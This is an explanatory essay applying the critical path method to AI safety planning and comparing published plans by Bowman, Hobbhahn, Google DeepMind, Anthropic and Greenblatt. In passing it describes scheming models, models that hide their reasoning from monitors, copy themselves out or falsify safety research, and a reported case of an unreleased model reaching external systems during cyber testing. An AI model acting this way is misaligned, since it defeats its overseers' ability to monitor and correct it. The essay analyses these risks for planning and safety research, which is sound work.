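# Which safety measures must come first before advanced AI is deployed

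## What does it mean for a safety measure to be on the critical path?

Here, advanced AI means systems at least as capable as the leading models of 2026, which write software, run experiments and can work for hours or days with little supervision. A few companies, called frontier developers, train them. Methods for alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, are still imperfect. A system that secretly pursued other goals, which researchers call scheming, could do great damage in a company that relied on it. People who plan for the safe deployment of advanced AI therefore want several things in place first: tests for dangerous abilities, ways to monitor models, laws or agreements that hold for every developer, and protection for the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

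These measures take very different amounts of time, and some cannot begin until others have finished. A delay to one measure may therefore set the whole plan back a year, while the same delay to another may not set it back at all. Since the late 1950s, engineers have used the critical path method to identify which delays hold up a plan. The method also gives a fairly exact meaning to the claim that a measure "must come first". Such a measure is a prerequisite, meaning a result, test, security measure or agreement that must exist before anyone can safely take a later step.

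### Deployment begins inside the company

Developers put a model to work well before its public launch. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. In its report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo expects the most advanced systems to be used this way first. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, described another Anthropic model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that the company had no plan to release. Staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and tasks that a model carries out by itself over many steps. A safety rule that took effect only at public launch would never apply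 to a model that is only used internally.

Internal use carries its own dangers. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by the policy research institute IAPS, points out that internal systems may be well ahead of public ones in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, which makes them a target for thieves. It also considers future models that might copy themselves onto company servers or corrupt the training of their successors. Anthropic's risk assessment of Mythos Preview considers a model that uses its access to tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Research results are steps in any schedule of safety measures, so a falsified result would lead people to mark a step complete when it was not.

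Outsiders see little of how AI companies use their models internally. When a public product goes wrong, users complain and the company often fixes it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that internal use faces no comparable pressure and that governments can see very little of it. Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice have begun to cover internal use.

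For planning purposes, "before deployment" means at least two dates, the start of internal use and the public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) assigns isolated test environments to the research stage, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal use, and protection against misuse at scale to public release. A safeguard scheduled well ahead of the public launch may therefore be too late for internal use.

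### The critical path method

James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand, and Morgan Walker, an engineer at the chemical company DuPont, began work on the critical path method around the start of 1957. DuPont wanted a better way to schedule the construction of its plants. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) complained that the groups working on a large project each made their own plans, and that planners tried to settle sequence, timing and cost all at once. They proposed that planners first identify the project's jobs and the order in which they have to happen, and only then schedule them by adding durations and dates.

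To make the plan, planners identify which jobs must come immediately before each job, which come immediately after it, and which can be done at the same time. They draw these relationships as a network of arrows from the start of the project to its end, then do the remaining arithmetic in two passes.

The forward pass finds the earliest time at which each point in the network can occur. A job can start only when all the jobs it depends on have finished, so the slowest of them decides. If E(j) is the earliest time for point j, and d(i,j) is the duration of the job that leads from point i to point j, then

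E(j) = the largest value of E(i) + d(i,j), taken over all jobs that lead into j.

The backward pass starts from the date by which the whole must be complete and subtracts. The latest acceptable time for point i is

L(i) = the smallest value of L(j) − d(i,j), taken over all jobs that lead out of i.

The slack of a job, which Kelley and Walker called "total float", is the time available for it minus the time it needs, L(j) − E(i) − d(i,j). If the planner sets the end date at the earliest possible finish, some jobs have no slack, and these jobs form at least one unbroken chain from beginning to end, called the critical path. A month's delay anywhere on it delays the whole project by a month.

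DuPont tried the method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant. The company's usual scheduling group had already listed the deliveries it considered critical. The test team ignored that list and put all 156 design and delivery constraints into the network. Only seven proved critical, and the usual group had missed three of them. About one in ten of the construction jobs was critical. According to the computer runs, the project could finish two months early at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for a 1% increase in direct variable cost, because only those few jobs needed hurrying. Kelley and Walker remarked that a manager without this information would probably have launched an "across-the-board" crash programme.

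These figures are predictions by the method's inventors, since the company did not follow the test team's schedule when it built the plant. Kelley and Walker allowed that the first two months might reflect padding in the original estimate. Better evidence came from maintenance shutdowns at DuPont's Louisville plant, where the method cut average downtime by about 25%, according to the memoir *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989). The memoir also plays down the more elaborate mathematics. In Kelley's view, a sensible network with early times, late times and float supplies 90% of the value.

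Kelley and Walker called the critical path the "main chain". The US Navy's team for the Polaris missile, working separately, coined the phrase "critical path" for its own technique, PERT, described in the Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958). PERT is closer to AI safety planning because it dealt with research and development. The Navy team asked engineers for three durations per activity, an optimistic one (a), a most likely one (m) and a pessimistic one (b), and combined them into an expected duration of (a + 4m + b) / 6. A study that will probably need 9 months, but could take as few as 6 or as many as 24, has an expected duration of 11 months. This is two months more than the most likely figure because research can overrun by much more than it can finish early.

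The team also recognised that an event's latest acceptable time may fall before its earliest possible time. Slack is then negative, and the event cannot happen on time.

### A worked schedule

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that in 24 months a frontier developer will have a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. That date is a capability deadline, meaning the date when AI gains an ability that makes a given safety measure necessary. Two measures have to work by then.

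One measure is a set of evaluations that can reliably show whether a model has the ability. The developer needs 3 months to define the ability, 6 to build the tests, 9 to try them on successive models and compare the results with expert judgement, and 3 for outside review. The other measure is a data centre secure enough to keep the weights from a hostile state. Design and permits take 6 months, construction takes 24, and moving in and testing the defences takes another 6.

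| Chain | Steps, in months | Earliest finish | Capability deadline | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 3 + 6 + 9 + 3 | month 21 | month 24 | 3 months |
| Secure data centre | 6 + 24 + 6 | month 36 | month 24 | −12 months |

Now suppose a donor offers money to speed things up, and the evaluation team gets it because it is easier to talk to and quicker to hire for. The 9-month trial shrinks to 3 months, so the evaluations are ready in month 15 and their slack rises from 3 months to 9. But both measures still won't be in place until month 36. Taking the same six months off construction would put both in place by month 30. Construction is the bottleneck, meaning a prerequisite on the critical path, so speeding it up brings safe deployment nearer.

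The data centre does not stay the bottleneck forever. Saving 12 months on it meets the deadline. Saving 15 makes the two chains equally long, after which further savings on the building don't shorten the project unless the evaluations speed up too. Kelley and Walker found in their computer runs that more of a project's jobs become critical as the project gets shorter. A list of bottlenecks therefore goes out of date, most quickly when people act on it.

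The table measures the evaluations against the capability deadline, which gives them 3 months of slack. That is the right figure if the model goes into use in month 24 whether or not both safety measures are ready. If the developer waited for both, the evaluations could finish as late as month 36 without causing any delay, which would give them 15 months of slack. How urgent a safety measure is therefore depends in part on whether the developer will wait for the others.

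The lead time of a measure is the time between starting it and having it work. For the data centre it is 36 months. Subtracting the lead time from the deadline gives the last safe starting date, which in this case was a year ago. Physical security tends to be like that, and a later section takes up its lead times. (Writers on AI policy sometimes use "lead time" for the months by which one company is ahead of the next. That is the developer's lead, a different quantity.)

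A slack of minus 12 months makes the planned date infeasible. According to the Navy report, planners can respond to an infeasible date by changing the resources, the performance demanded, or the date itself. The developer in the example could pay for faster construction, settle for a less ambitious form of protection, or hold the model back for a year. It could also go ahead without protection, an option that a construction schedule doesn't include.

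### Where the comparison with construction breaks down

A chemical company sets the deadline for its own plant and can move it if the work runs late. In the Navy report's illustration, the final event was scheduled for week 82, but the engineers' estimates put it in week 92. The chance of meeting the schedule was about 5%, so the date was moved to week 90. The people responsible for a secure data centre can't move a capability deadline, because other teams set it by training better models, and some of those teams work for competitors.

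OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a case in which such a date arrived. Developers define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they consider stronger safeguards necessary. OpenAI had earlier judged that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold when it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. After further tests, the company concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold, and the stronger safeguards became a requirement.

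Nobody knows such dates far in advance, and planning for the average date is a mistake. Suppose the deadline in the worked schedule is equally likely to fall in month 18, 24 or 30. The evaluations still have 3 months of slack before the average deadline of month 24, but there is a one in three chance that the deadline falls in month 18 and they are late. Finishing them 3 months sooner would now help, since good tests are useful even without a secure data centre. It would still not get both measures ready on time, because the data centre is late in all three cases.

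A deadline may even pass without anyone noticing. According to Axios, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. A company in that position has set a threshold but has only a rough idea of whether its model has crossed it.

Developers can move their own deadlines, and OpenAI did so that same month. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. The company's statement, quoted at length in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for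 safety*, also describes a two-week halt in training for models it meant to deploy. The large run was to wait until smaller experiments validated the safeguards, which put safety work on the critical path of capability development for those weeks. The pause applied only to OpenAI, and an analyst told Axios that Anthropic, which had made no such commitment, would most likely pull ahead as a result.

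The list of steps is another weak point. Kelley and Walker could break a chemical plant down into 393 jobs because people had built chemical plants before. Even so, design changes and a decision to use fewer subcontractors altered about 40% of the plan within months. The method made the plan easy to update, with only a tenth of the original effort, but everyone involved knew what a finished plant looked like. The Navy team gave three reasons why research is harder to plan: it is intellectual work and so harder to measure, there is little earlier experience to base a schedule on, and unpredictable results force frequent changes. All three apply to alignment, probably more strongly than to missiles. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a case in which monitored internal use of a model exposed behaviour that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI had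 to add new ones.

Discovering a forgotten requirement can lengthen a schedule but cannot shorten it. A finish date computed from today's list of safety measures is therefore best read as the earliest possible date, even if every estimated duration is correct.

### Required steps and alternative routes

Discovering another way to do a job can shorten a schedule, but the classical critical path method does not allow for this. In a Kelley and Walker diagram, every arrow leading into a point must be complete before work continues. This is a fair description of a building site, where nothing can substitute for the foundations. Safety goals, however, can often be reached by several routes. When any one route is enough, the fastest one determines the earliest time the goal can be reached, so the forward pass takes the smallest of the routes' finish times instead of the largest.

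In the hypothetical example above, the new data centre is due in month 36. If the developer could also refit part of an existing site in 20 months, and the result protected the weights well enough, the security requirement would be met in month 20. The new building would then no longer be on the critical path, even though its construction would be no faster. The evaluations, at 21 months, would become the longest chain, and both measures would be ready before the deadline.

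A plan's odds also depend on whether it needs all of its measures or only one of them. If it needs three measures, each with an independent 80% chance of being ready in time, the chance that all three are ready is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With six such measures, it falls to 26%. Alternatives raise the odds. If either of two independent routes is enough and each has a 50% chance of success, the plan fails only if both fail, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, nearly as high as for a single route with an 80% chance.

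When several safety measures must all work, backups are valuable in places where they are easy to overlook. If three independent measures each have an 80% chance of working, the chance that all three work is 51%. Adding an independent backup to each, even one that works only half the time, raises the chance of meeting each requirement to 90% and the chance of meeting all three to 73%.

The assumption of independence is often false for AI safety. Without it, the chance that all three required measures are ready could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and the chance that at least one of the two alternatives succeeds could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on how their failures overlap. Failures are most likely to overlap because of a shared cause. Several measures may need the same few specialists or the same source of money, for example, and an early capability deadline affects all of them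 at once. Shared causes make required measures somewhat more likely to succeed together, so the 51% estimate may be too low, but they also make backups less valuable. If a model learns to leave its real reasoning out of what it writes, two monitoring methods that both rely on reading that writing will probably fail together.

A safety measure is not strictly a prerequisite if it has a working substitute, since only one of the options has to be ready in time. Much of the disagreement about what "must" come first is about whether a substitute works. To work, it has to be ready by the same deadline and address the same danger, and many substitutes do so only in part. Close monitoring, for example, lets a developer get by with less confidence in a model's alignment, but only while the model is unable to defeat the monitoring. A plan's chance of success also depends on outside conditions. Google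 DeepMind's safety plan rests on several assumptions about how AI will develop, so any estimate of whether it will succeed has to factor in the chance that those assumptions hold.

### The order of developments and their speed

The worked schedule suggests that the problem with unprepared deployment is the order of events, which is a narrower complaint than the common one that AI is moving too fast. If every date in the example moves back by a year, including the start of the data centre, the slack is still minus 12 months. If everything takes 50% longer, the capability deadline falls in month 36 and the data centre opens in month 54, so the shortfall grows to 18 months. Closing the gap requires changing one chain relative to the other, for example by delaying the dangerous capability alone by 12 months or by finishing the data centre 12 months sooner.

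In practice, few slowdowns would be uniform. A limit on large training runs would hold back new models while construction and legislation continued, so it would change the order of events as well as their speed. Delay also leaves time for measures that nobody has yet thought to put on the list. Working to finish a particular safeguard before a particular capability arrives is cheaper and better targeted, but it fails if the planners picked the wrong safeguard. The less one trusts the list, the stronger the case for general delay. Gradual progress has some of the same advantages, because each small step in capability is a chance to find out what the list left out.

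With Mythos, Anthropic got the order right for one kind of deployment. The company had called the model too dangerous for the general public. In May 2026, it announced that swift progress on stronger safeguards would let it offer models of that level to all its customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). The safeguards were both a prerequisite for wide release and a bottleneck, since progress on them brought the release nearer. They were not a prerequisite for internal use, which had begun before the public knew the model existed.

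Reordering is limited because some safety work tests the dangerous model itself and cannot start until that model exists. Delaying the model delays the test equally, so a later capability deadline adds no slack. The only slack comes from the interval between the end of training and first use, which the developer chooses. Suppose a test takes nine weeks and starts when training ends. If the developer announces the model six weeks later, the test will finish three weeks after the announcement. If staff start using the model the day training ends, they will have used it for nine weeks by the time the test finishes.

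## What do published safety plans put first?

Some safety work cannot start until a dangerous model exists, so a safety plan has to cover what should happen before then and how much time to allow afterwards. Plans differ on both, largely because they assume different amounts of time. One plan allows for a delay of three months, another for ten years. A measure that takes two years to prepare fits easily into the second plan, but fits into the first only if somebody has already begun it.

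### Keeping up with the frontier

*The Checklist* (September 2024) lists what Anthropic or a similar company would have to achieve for the development of superhuman AI to go well. Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote it as a personal view. Parts of it are out of date, but it is an early and unusually full attempt to put the work in order. Its three chapters are divided by what the developer's best models can do. The dividing line is transformative AI, which Bowman defined roughly as AI that could take over any job people can do remotely, including AI research. He thought such AI would probably arrive this decade, if it is possible at all.

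The first goal on the list is to stay close to the frontier. Bowman called this "perhaps our top priority" in the first chapter, subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding. He reasoned that safety researchers need access to the most advanced technology. A developer that could not find enough computing power, or missed an important change in methods, would lose most of its chance to contribute.

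In terms of the critical path method, Bowman made capability a prerequisite for safety work, but capability also sets the deadline for that work. A better model gives the safety team something more realistic to study and brings forward the date by which the team has to finish. How far the deadline moves depends on the competition. If a rival would have built an equally capable model a month later, staying ahead of it brings the deadline forward by about a month. If the rival speeds up to catch up, the deadline moves further, and every developer can use the same argument to justify its own pace.

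Most of the other goals also belong to the first chapter, which Bowman called Preparation. Developers need alignment training good enough for early transformative AI. It need not be perfect, because they would not yet trust these systems with the most important decisions and would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. They also need safeguards that prevent serious harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. All the technical plans discussed here include some form of these safeguards. Developers should also keep a few draft safety cases up to date. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company could use the gaps in its drafts to decide which research to do next.

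Anthropic sorted its models into numbered safety levels, with stricter protections at each level. Bowman wanted strong tests for the next level to exist by the time models reached the current one, even though such tests would look premature. He argued that it takes many attempts to get a test right, and that the stricter protections could also take a long time to put in place.

In the second chapter, AI systems do much of the safety research. By the end of it, the developer must have completely solved the core of alignment, or solved something almost as hard, such as corrigibility, meaning that a system reliably lets people correct it or shut it down. Bowman warned that many tasks from the first chapter would still be unfinished when the second began, and that the second could end abruptly if AI systems began to improve AI very quickly. The third chapter, in which models are broadly superhuman,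 sets no goals. Bowman expected that by then Anthropic would already have made its most important decisions and it would be too late to recover from major errors.

One of Bowman's prerequisites was that widely trusted independent organisations judge whether a safety case is good enough. He considered this the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not address directly, since the company could do little to set up such an organisation without giving it a conflict of interest.

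### Two minimum requirements

Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, found Bowman's list insufficient for what was at stake. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research but was giving his own opinion, wrote for a hypothetical company that expects to build an AI able to replace one of its top researchers by 2027, and that will follow his plan if it delays the company by no more than three months. Because time was so short, he did not want to count on luck, so he assumed that there would be no major breakthrough in alignment and no important new treaty, and that developers would go on building models in much the same way.

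He then proposed two minimum requirements for such a company. First, by the time an AI can replace a top researcher, the company must protect its model weights at SL4 or higher. SL4 is the fourth of five levels on a scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from stopping amateur attackers (SL1) to stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states (SL5). Second, the first AI to speed up alignment research significantly, for instance tenfold, must not be scheming successfully. This requirement is met if the AI is not scheming, or if the developer detects the scheming or stops the AI's plans from working.

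Hobbhahn singled out these two because so much else depends on them. If somebody steals the weights, or the model copies itself out of the company, nobody can guarantee that its new users will apply any of the other safety measures. If the first AI research assistant is scheming, the developer cannot trust its research. If both requirements are met, the developer could use that AI to do what would have been a century of human safety research in less than a year, and apply the results to the next system. The plan therefore covers only how to reach a safe starting point, and leaves most of the safety research for afterward.

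Hobbhahn sorted safety measures into two layers. The first, which he regarded as absolutely required, includes research into when and why models scheme, tests of whether the defences work, and an effort to keep models reasoning in words that people can read. He would accept twice the running cost to keep that reasoning readable in ordinary uses, and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones. The second layer includes better alignment training, a stronger safety culture and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

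Bowman's first chapter featured interpretability prominently as one of Anthropic's main research bets. Hobbhahn ranked it lower because he assumed a closer deadline, only two or three years away. He still wanted the research to continue, but he thought it was too risky to bet on working out the fundamentals first in that time.

He acknowledged the plan's weak points, noting that a company that refuses to pause for more than three months may also refuse to accept the tradeoffs of keeping its AI's reasoning readable.

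### How necessary is a prerequisite?

Hobbhahn wrote that any plan without the first layer would very likely have catastrophic results. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, liked the plan but objected to this claim. Taken literally, it implied that catastrophe was very likely even if a developer had Hobbhahn's main line of defence against scheming and lacked only the backup. Shah thought the main defence alone would very likely stop the first research AI from scheming successfully, which was the goal Hobbhahn had set. He also thought it reasonable to imagine a good outcome without SL4 security, even if only by luck. He thought the listed measures could still be worth taking because they reduce risk, even where they are not strictly necessary.

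A reply, apparently by Hobbhahn, accepted the point. He wrote that it would be more accurate to say that leaving out these measures carries more risk than he is willing to take, and that his limit is far below a 100% chance of catastrophe.

A safety measure is a prerequisite in a weaker sense than walls are for a roof, because a company can deploy a model without the measure, and often nothing will go wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of disaster is 4% with two lines of defence and 10% with one. Someone who accepts a 5% risk will call the second line a prerequisite, while someone who accepts 15% will call it a useful extra. They will draw up different lists of what must come first even though they agree about how every measure works.

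A plan that doesn't state how much risk it accepts leaves its list of requirements partly unexplained. Hobbhahn acknowledged this defect in his own post and wanted a better version to be based on an explicit level of acceptable risk, with measures chosen to keep risk within that level.

### Planning without a date

Shah was also the first author of Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental work.) The DeepMind researchers considered it plausible that such systems would exist by 2030 but did not plan around that date. They wanted measures that developers could adopt quickly when needed, so they focused on ones that fit how companies already train and run models. Their aim was to make the exact deadline matter less than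 it did for Hobbhahn, who had picked one and asked what would fit before it.

The plan has one order of steps for misuse and another for misalignment. For misuse, the developer first works out how somebody could cause severe harm with a model and tests whether the model has the necessary abilities. If it does, the developer protects the weights, restricts who can use the dangerous abilities and watches for abuse, then attacks its own safeguards to check whether they are strong enough. The first requirement is therefore a reliable test, because the developer uses the results to decide which protections the model needs.

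The first step against misalignment is good supervision during training. People have to be able to tell whether an answer is good, even when the work is too complex for them to judge unaided, so the researchers proposed that AI systems help them judge it. Containment is a second line of defence in case the training fails. Both sequences lead up to a safety case.

This approach assumes that AI will improve fairly smoothly, so that a small increase in computing power or research effort won't make general ability leap far ahead. If it did, tests on one model would be a poor guide to the next, and there would be no time to put even a quick measure in place. But AI systems that do research could supply a great deal of effort in a few months, so even progress that is smooth relative to effort may leave very little time.

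### Goals with dates

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, from early 2026, lists public goals with target dates in security, protection against misuse, alignment and policy. Many of the goals require several departments to work together, and the company hopes that making the dates public will help them do so. It also promised to develop proposals for policymakers by July 1, 2026, under which requirements on developers would grow stricter as risk rises. The goals run in parallel, so the roadmap, unlike the other plans, has no first step.

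Anthropic's record on its 2026 goals is mixed. It finished an internal report on data retention in March, then decided in May not to set a dated goal for the next stage because it expected other internal processes to continue that work. It also moved the date for one phase of its long-term security research from May to the end of September to free resources for more immediate security work.

The clearest success was in red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic aimed to develop an automated method that would do better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways around the safeguards. It met this goal ahead of the January 1, 2027 target. It compared the automated system with bounties run between April and September on its biological weapons classifiers, which block dangerous questions and answers. Across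 eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

Red-teaming has to be repeated after every change to the safeguards, so doing it faster saves time with each new model. But the comparison covers only one kind of danger. Anthropic set the goal partly to stay ahead of state-backed attackers with large teams, which is much harder than beating bounty hunters on eight questions.

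The outcome of the alignment goal is less clear. Anthropic aimed to have, by October 1, a systematic way of checking its training data and its models' behaviour against Claude's constitution, the document describing how it wants its models to behave. On October 19 it marked this goal as retired, whereas it marked the red-teaming goal as completed. It reported at the time that it had kept the constitution up to date and that an automated assessment compared its models with the document.

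The remaining goals leave little room for delay. Anthropic thought it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers, and it expected to achieve most of the goals by then. Two have a target date of January 1, 2027: a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and a central record of all important AI development inside the company, which AI would search for signs of trouble. If AI reaches that level in early 2027, even a short delay would make these two measures late. A broad programme of security improvements has a target of July 2027, after the earliest date in the forecast.

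The deadline may be closer than the roadmap assumed. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. On November 9, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though Anthropic was uncertain about this.

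An outside review suggests an even earlier date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

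Neither finding is conclusive, because the threshold and the roadmap's forecast describe automated research in different words. But if the threshold is the right deadline for the two January goals, and the July models had crossed it, both measures will be at least five and a half months late.

The roadmap lists jobs and dates, but nothing in it obliges Anthropic to hold back a model when a goal slips. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company describes these items as public goals, not commitments, and that its safety policy as a whole leaves it almost free to decide what to release. Anthropic acknowledges that the goals may change, and promises to try not to weaken them merely because it cannot meet them. By contrast, Bowman's 2024 description of the company's policy said that Anthropic would pause deployment, further scaling or both if its safeguards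 could not demonstrably deal with a risk.

### Time and political will

A company that paused alone would risk losing its place to a competitor, which is one reason the companies' plans contain so little delay. Governments could change that, but a commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed out that the post assumes they won't act, and so leaves out the work that would make them more likely to step in.

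*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) starts from willingness to act. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several situations that differ in who takes the danger seriously and how much time that allows. In Plan A, there is enough will for a strong international agreement, and safety work gets about ten years. In Plan B, the US government helps extend the lead of American companies, which gives them perhaps one to three years. In Plan C, governments do little, but the leading company is willing to use its lead over competitors for safety work, which gives it months. In Plan D, the company as a whole is unwilling too, and a small team inside it has limited computing power and almost no extra time. The team uses what it has to get the models to do safety research and to prepare for a handoff, the point at which people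 leave most safety research and strategic decisions to AI systems.

Greenblatt added a Plan E, in which hardly anybody makes a dedicated effort and the main task is to create political will. He estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% in Plan A to 75% in Plan E.

The letters describe different circumstances rather than stages, and the first step depends on which circumstances hold. No single company can choose Plan A. With ten years, a developer could build the 36-month data centre from the worked schedule three times, but with six months it can use long projects only if it started them earlier. Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that most effort should go towards Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. A far safer plan may be a worse use of effort if the conditions for it are unlikely to arise.

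The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, works out Plan A in detail as a recommendation. In the scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would have arrived in 2030. The American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. (A later section covers the treaty.)

The delay in Plan A gives developers time to do the technical work in order. They first build strong systems for containing AI. They then create AI systems that are as capable as top human experts and are honest and cooperative, though not yet guaranteed to be so in every situation. Large numbers of these systems do alignment research, and developers use the results to build systems whose safety people can understand much better or even prove. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause continues.

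### Where to spend a short lead

Greenblatt and a co-author also wrote a draft alignment roadmap to accompany *AI 2040*. It covers the less favourable Plan C, in which a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but cannot stop the others. The roadmap has four phases. The models' abilities determine when the second and third begin, and the fourth begins once the company trusts its models enough for a handoff.

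| Phase | What opens it | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | Develop methods while models are too weak to pose a major existential risk directly |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI speeds up the labour of AI research about threefold | Guard against scheming and get useful safety research out of the models |
| Pause | Models have the general ability that a handoff would require | Stop raising general ability and make the models trustworthy and good at safety research |
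| After handoff | The company hands over to AI systems it trusts | AI systems align their successors and deal with the remaining competitors |

The roadmap puts the pause late, though a company could pause at any time and a nervous one might prefer to stop early. A month of pausing produces more safety research when AI can do more of the work. To use invented figures, a company that can pause for four months would get 12 months' worth of research if it stopped when AI tripled the pace, and 40 months' worth if it waited until AI multiplied the pace by ten. Researchers can also learn more from studying the more capable models.

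Waiting even longer would probably not help, because people have to check the research. If reviewers can keep up with only ten times the normal pace, a model that could work thirty times as fast still yields 40 months of usable results, and it would be more dangerous. The ability to take over safety research is therefore a natural place to stop, provided that the models up to that point can be contained safely.

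This last condition is the weakest part of the argument. If containment stops working before the planned stopping point, the company would be running a serious risk by continuing. The roadmap accepts some of this risk in exchange for more time just before the handoff, but it allows for an earlier pause in certain cases. A company with an unusually long lead could stop twice. Poor security can also favour an early slowdown. If a rival country advances mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, it slows down whenever the leader does, so the leader loses very little. But it could make sense to go past the stopping point if the company can reliably contain more capable models and get more safety research out of them.

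The company should end the pause with some of its lead left, because the AI systems in charge after the handoff need time to develop safe successors before a less careful competitor catches up. They may also need time to share an alignment method with competitors or to persuade governments to restrain those competitors.

Before the handoff, the roadmap also has AI systems work on gaining more time. They could, for example, help develop technology for verifying international agreements, or demonstrate dangers that persuade governments to act. This would move the world from Plan C towards Plan B or A. Part of the schedule is therefore circular, because people need time to make AI labour trustworthy but would use AI labour to gain that time.

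Greenblatt and his co-author do not expect companies to follow this order. They predict that companies will raise capabilities past the stopping point too quickly while trying to keep people in charge for too long. AI systems would then take over the important work simply because people could no longer keep up. They think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the roadmap, because Plan C offers so little time.

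A company also has to know when it has entered each phase. If METR and Anthropic can disagree, with much of the same data, about whether models crossed a threshold in July, a company may realize several months late that the pause should have started. A company with a six-month lead could use up most of it before pausing.

### A plan or a playbook

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a playbook rather than a plan, meaning a collection of measures that each improve the odds of avoiding an AI takeover. He argued that a plan suits a goal like founding a company, where doing nothing guarantees failure and success depends on several identifiable steps. He thought the world had a real chance of avoiding a takeover even without much further effort, though not nearly a good enough one. The main measures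 were alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a careful leading AI developer and better information security. Some success with any of them helps a little, great success helps a lot, and each can help even if people badly neglect the others.

If Karnofsky is right, there may be no critical path. A plan that needs six measures fails if one is missing, whereas five out of six is a good result for a playbook. Shah's objection to Hobbhahn supports this view by showing how a developer might do without a measure listed as a requirement.

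The usual reply is that only a plan reveals the gaps. Hobbhahn wanted AI companies to publish detailed plans, leaving out secret information, so that governments, academics and the public could criticise and improve them. His own post shows the benefit, because it stated his assumptions about governments and a reader could see at once what was missing. The AI Futures Project likewise wanted to work things out step by step in *AI 2040*, whereas a more abstract account could have skipped the difficulties.

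Lead times make the reply stronger. Hobbhahn suspected that many of the security measures a company will need when AI automates its research take a few years to develop and do not feel urgent yet. They will exist in time only if somebody works backwards from the deadline, because people who choose whatever looks most useful this year from a playbook can easily miss them. Some measures also lose much of their value without others. For example, alignment training does little good if a thief can remove it from a stolen model, so it depends on security. Karnofsky's approach works well for measures that are quick to start and useful by themselves, but slow measures and those that others depend on need a schedule.

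### The plans compared

| Plan | What comes first | Time assumed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman, 2024 | Access to frontier models | Human-level AI this decade, superhuman AI months or years later | AI systems help to solve alignment fully |
| Hobbhahn, 2025 | SL4 security and a first research AI that cannot scheme successfully | AI that can replace a top researcher by 2027, at most three months' delay | That AI does safety research for the next system |
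| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Tests for dangerous abilities and good supervision in training | No fixed date, 2030 plausible | Safeguards to match, then a safety case |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No single step, as goals run in parallel | Automated research as soon as early 2027 | New goals as the company completes old ones |
| Plan A, as in *AI 2040* | International agreement | About ten years | Contained AI, then trustworthy AI researchers, then systems people can understand or prove safe |
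| Plan B of Greenblatt | US government support | Perhaps one to three years | Safety work during the extended lead |
| Plan C, as in the alignment roadmap | Methods for containing models and getting safety research from them | A lead of one to twelve months | A pause, then handoff |
| Plan D of Greenblatt | A small, committed team inside the company | Almost none | Safety research from AI, and the safest handoff the team can prepare |

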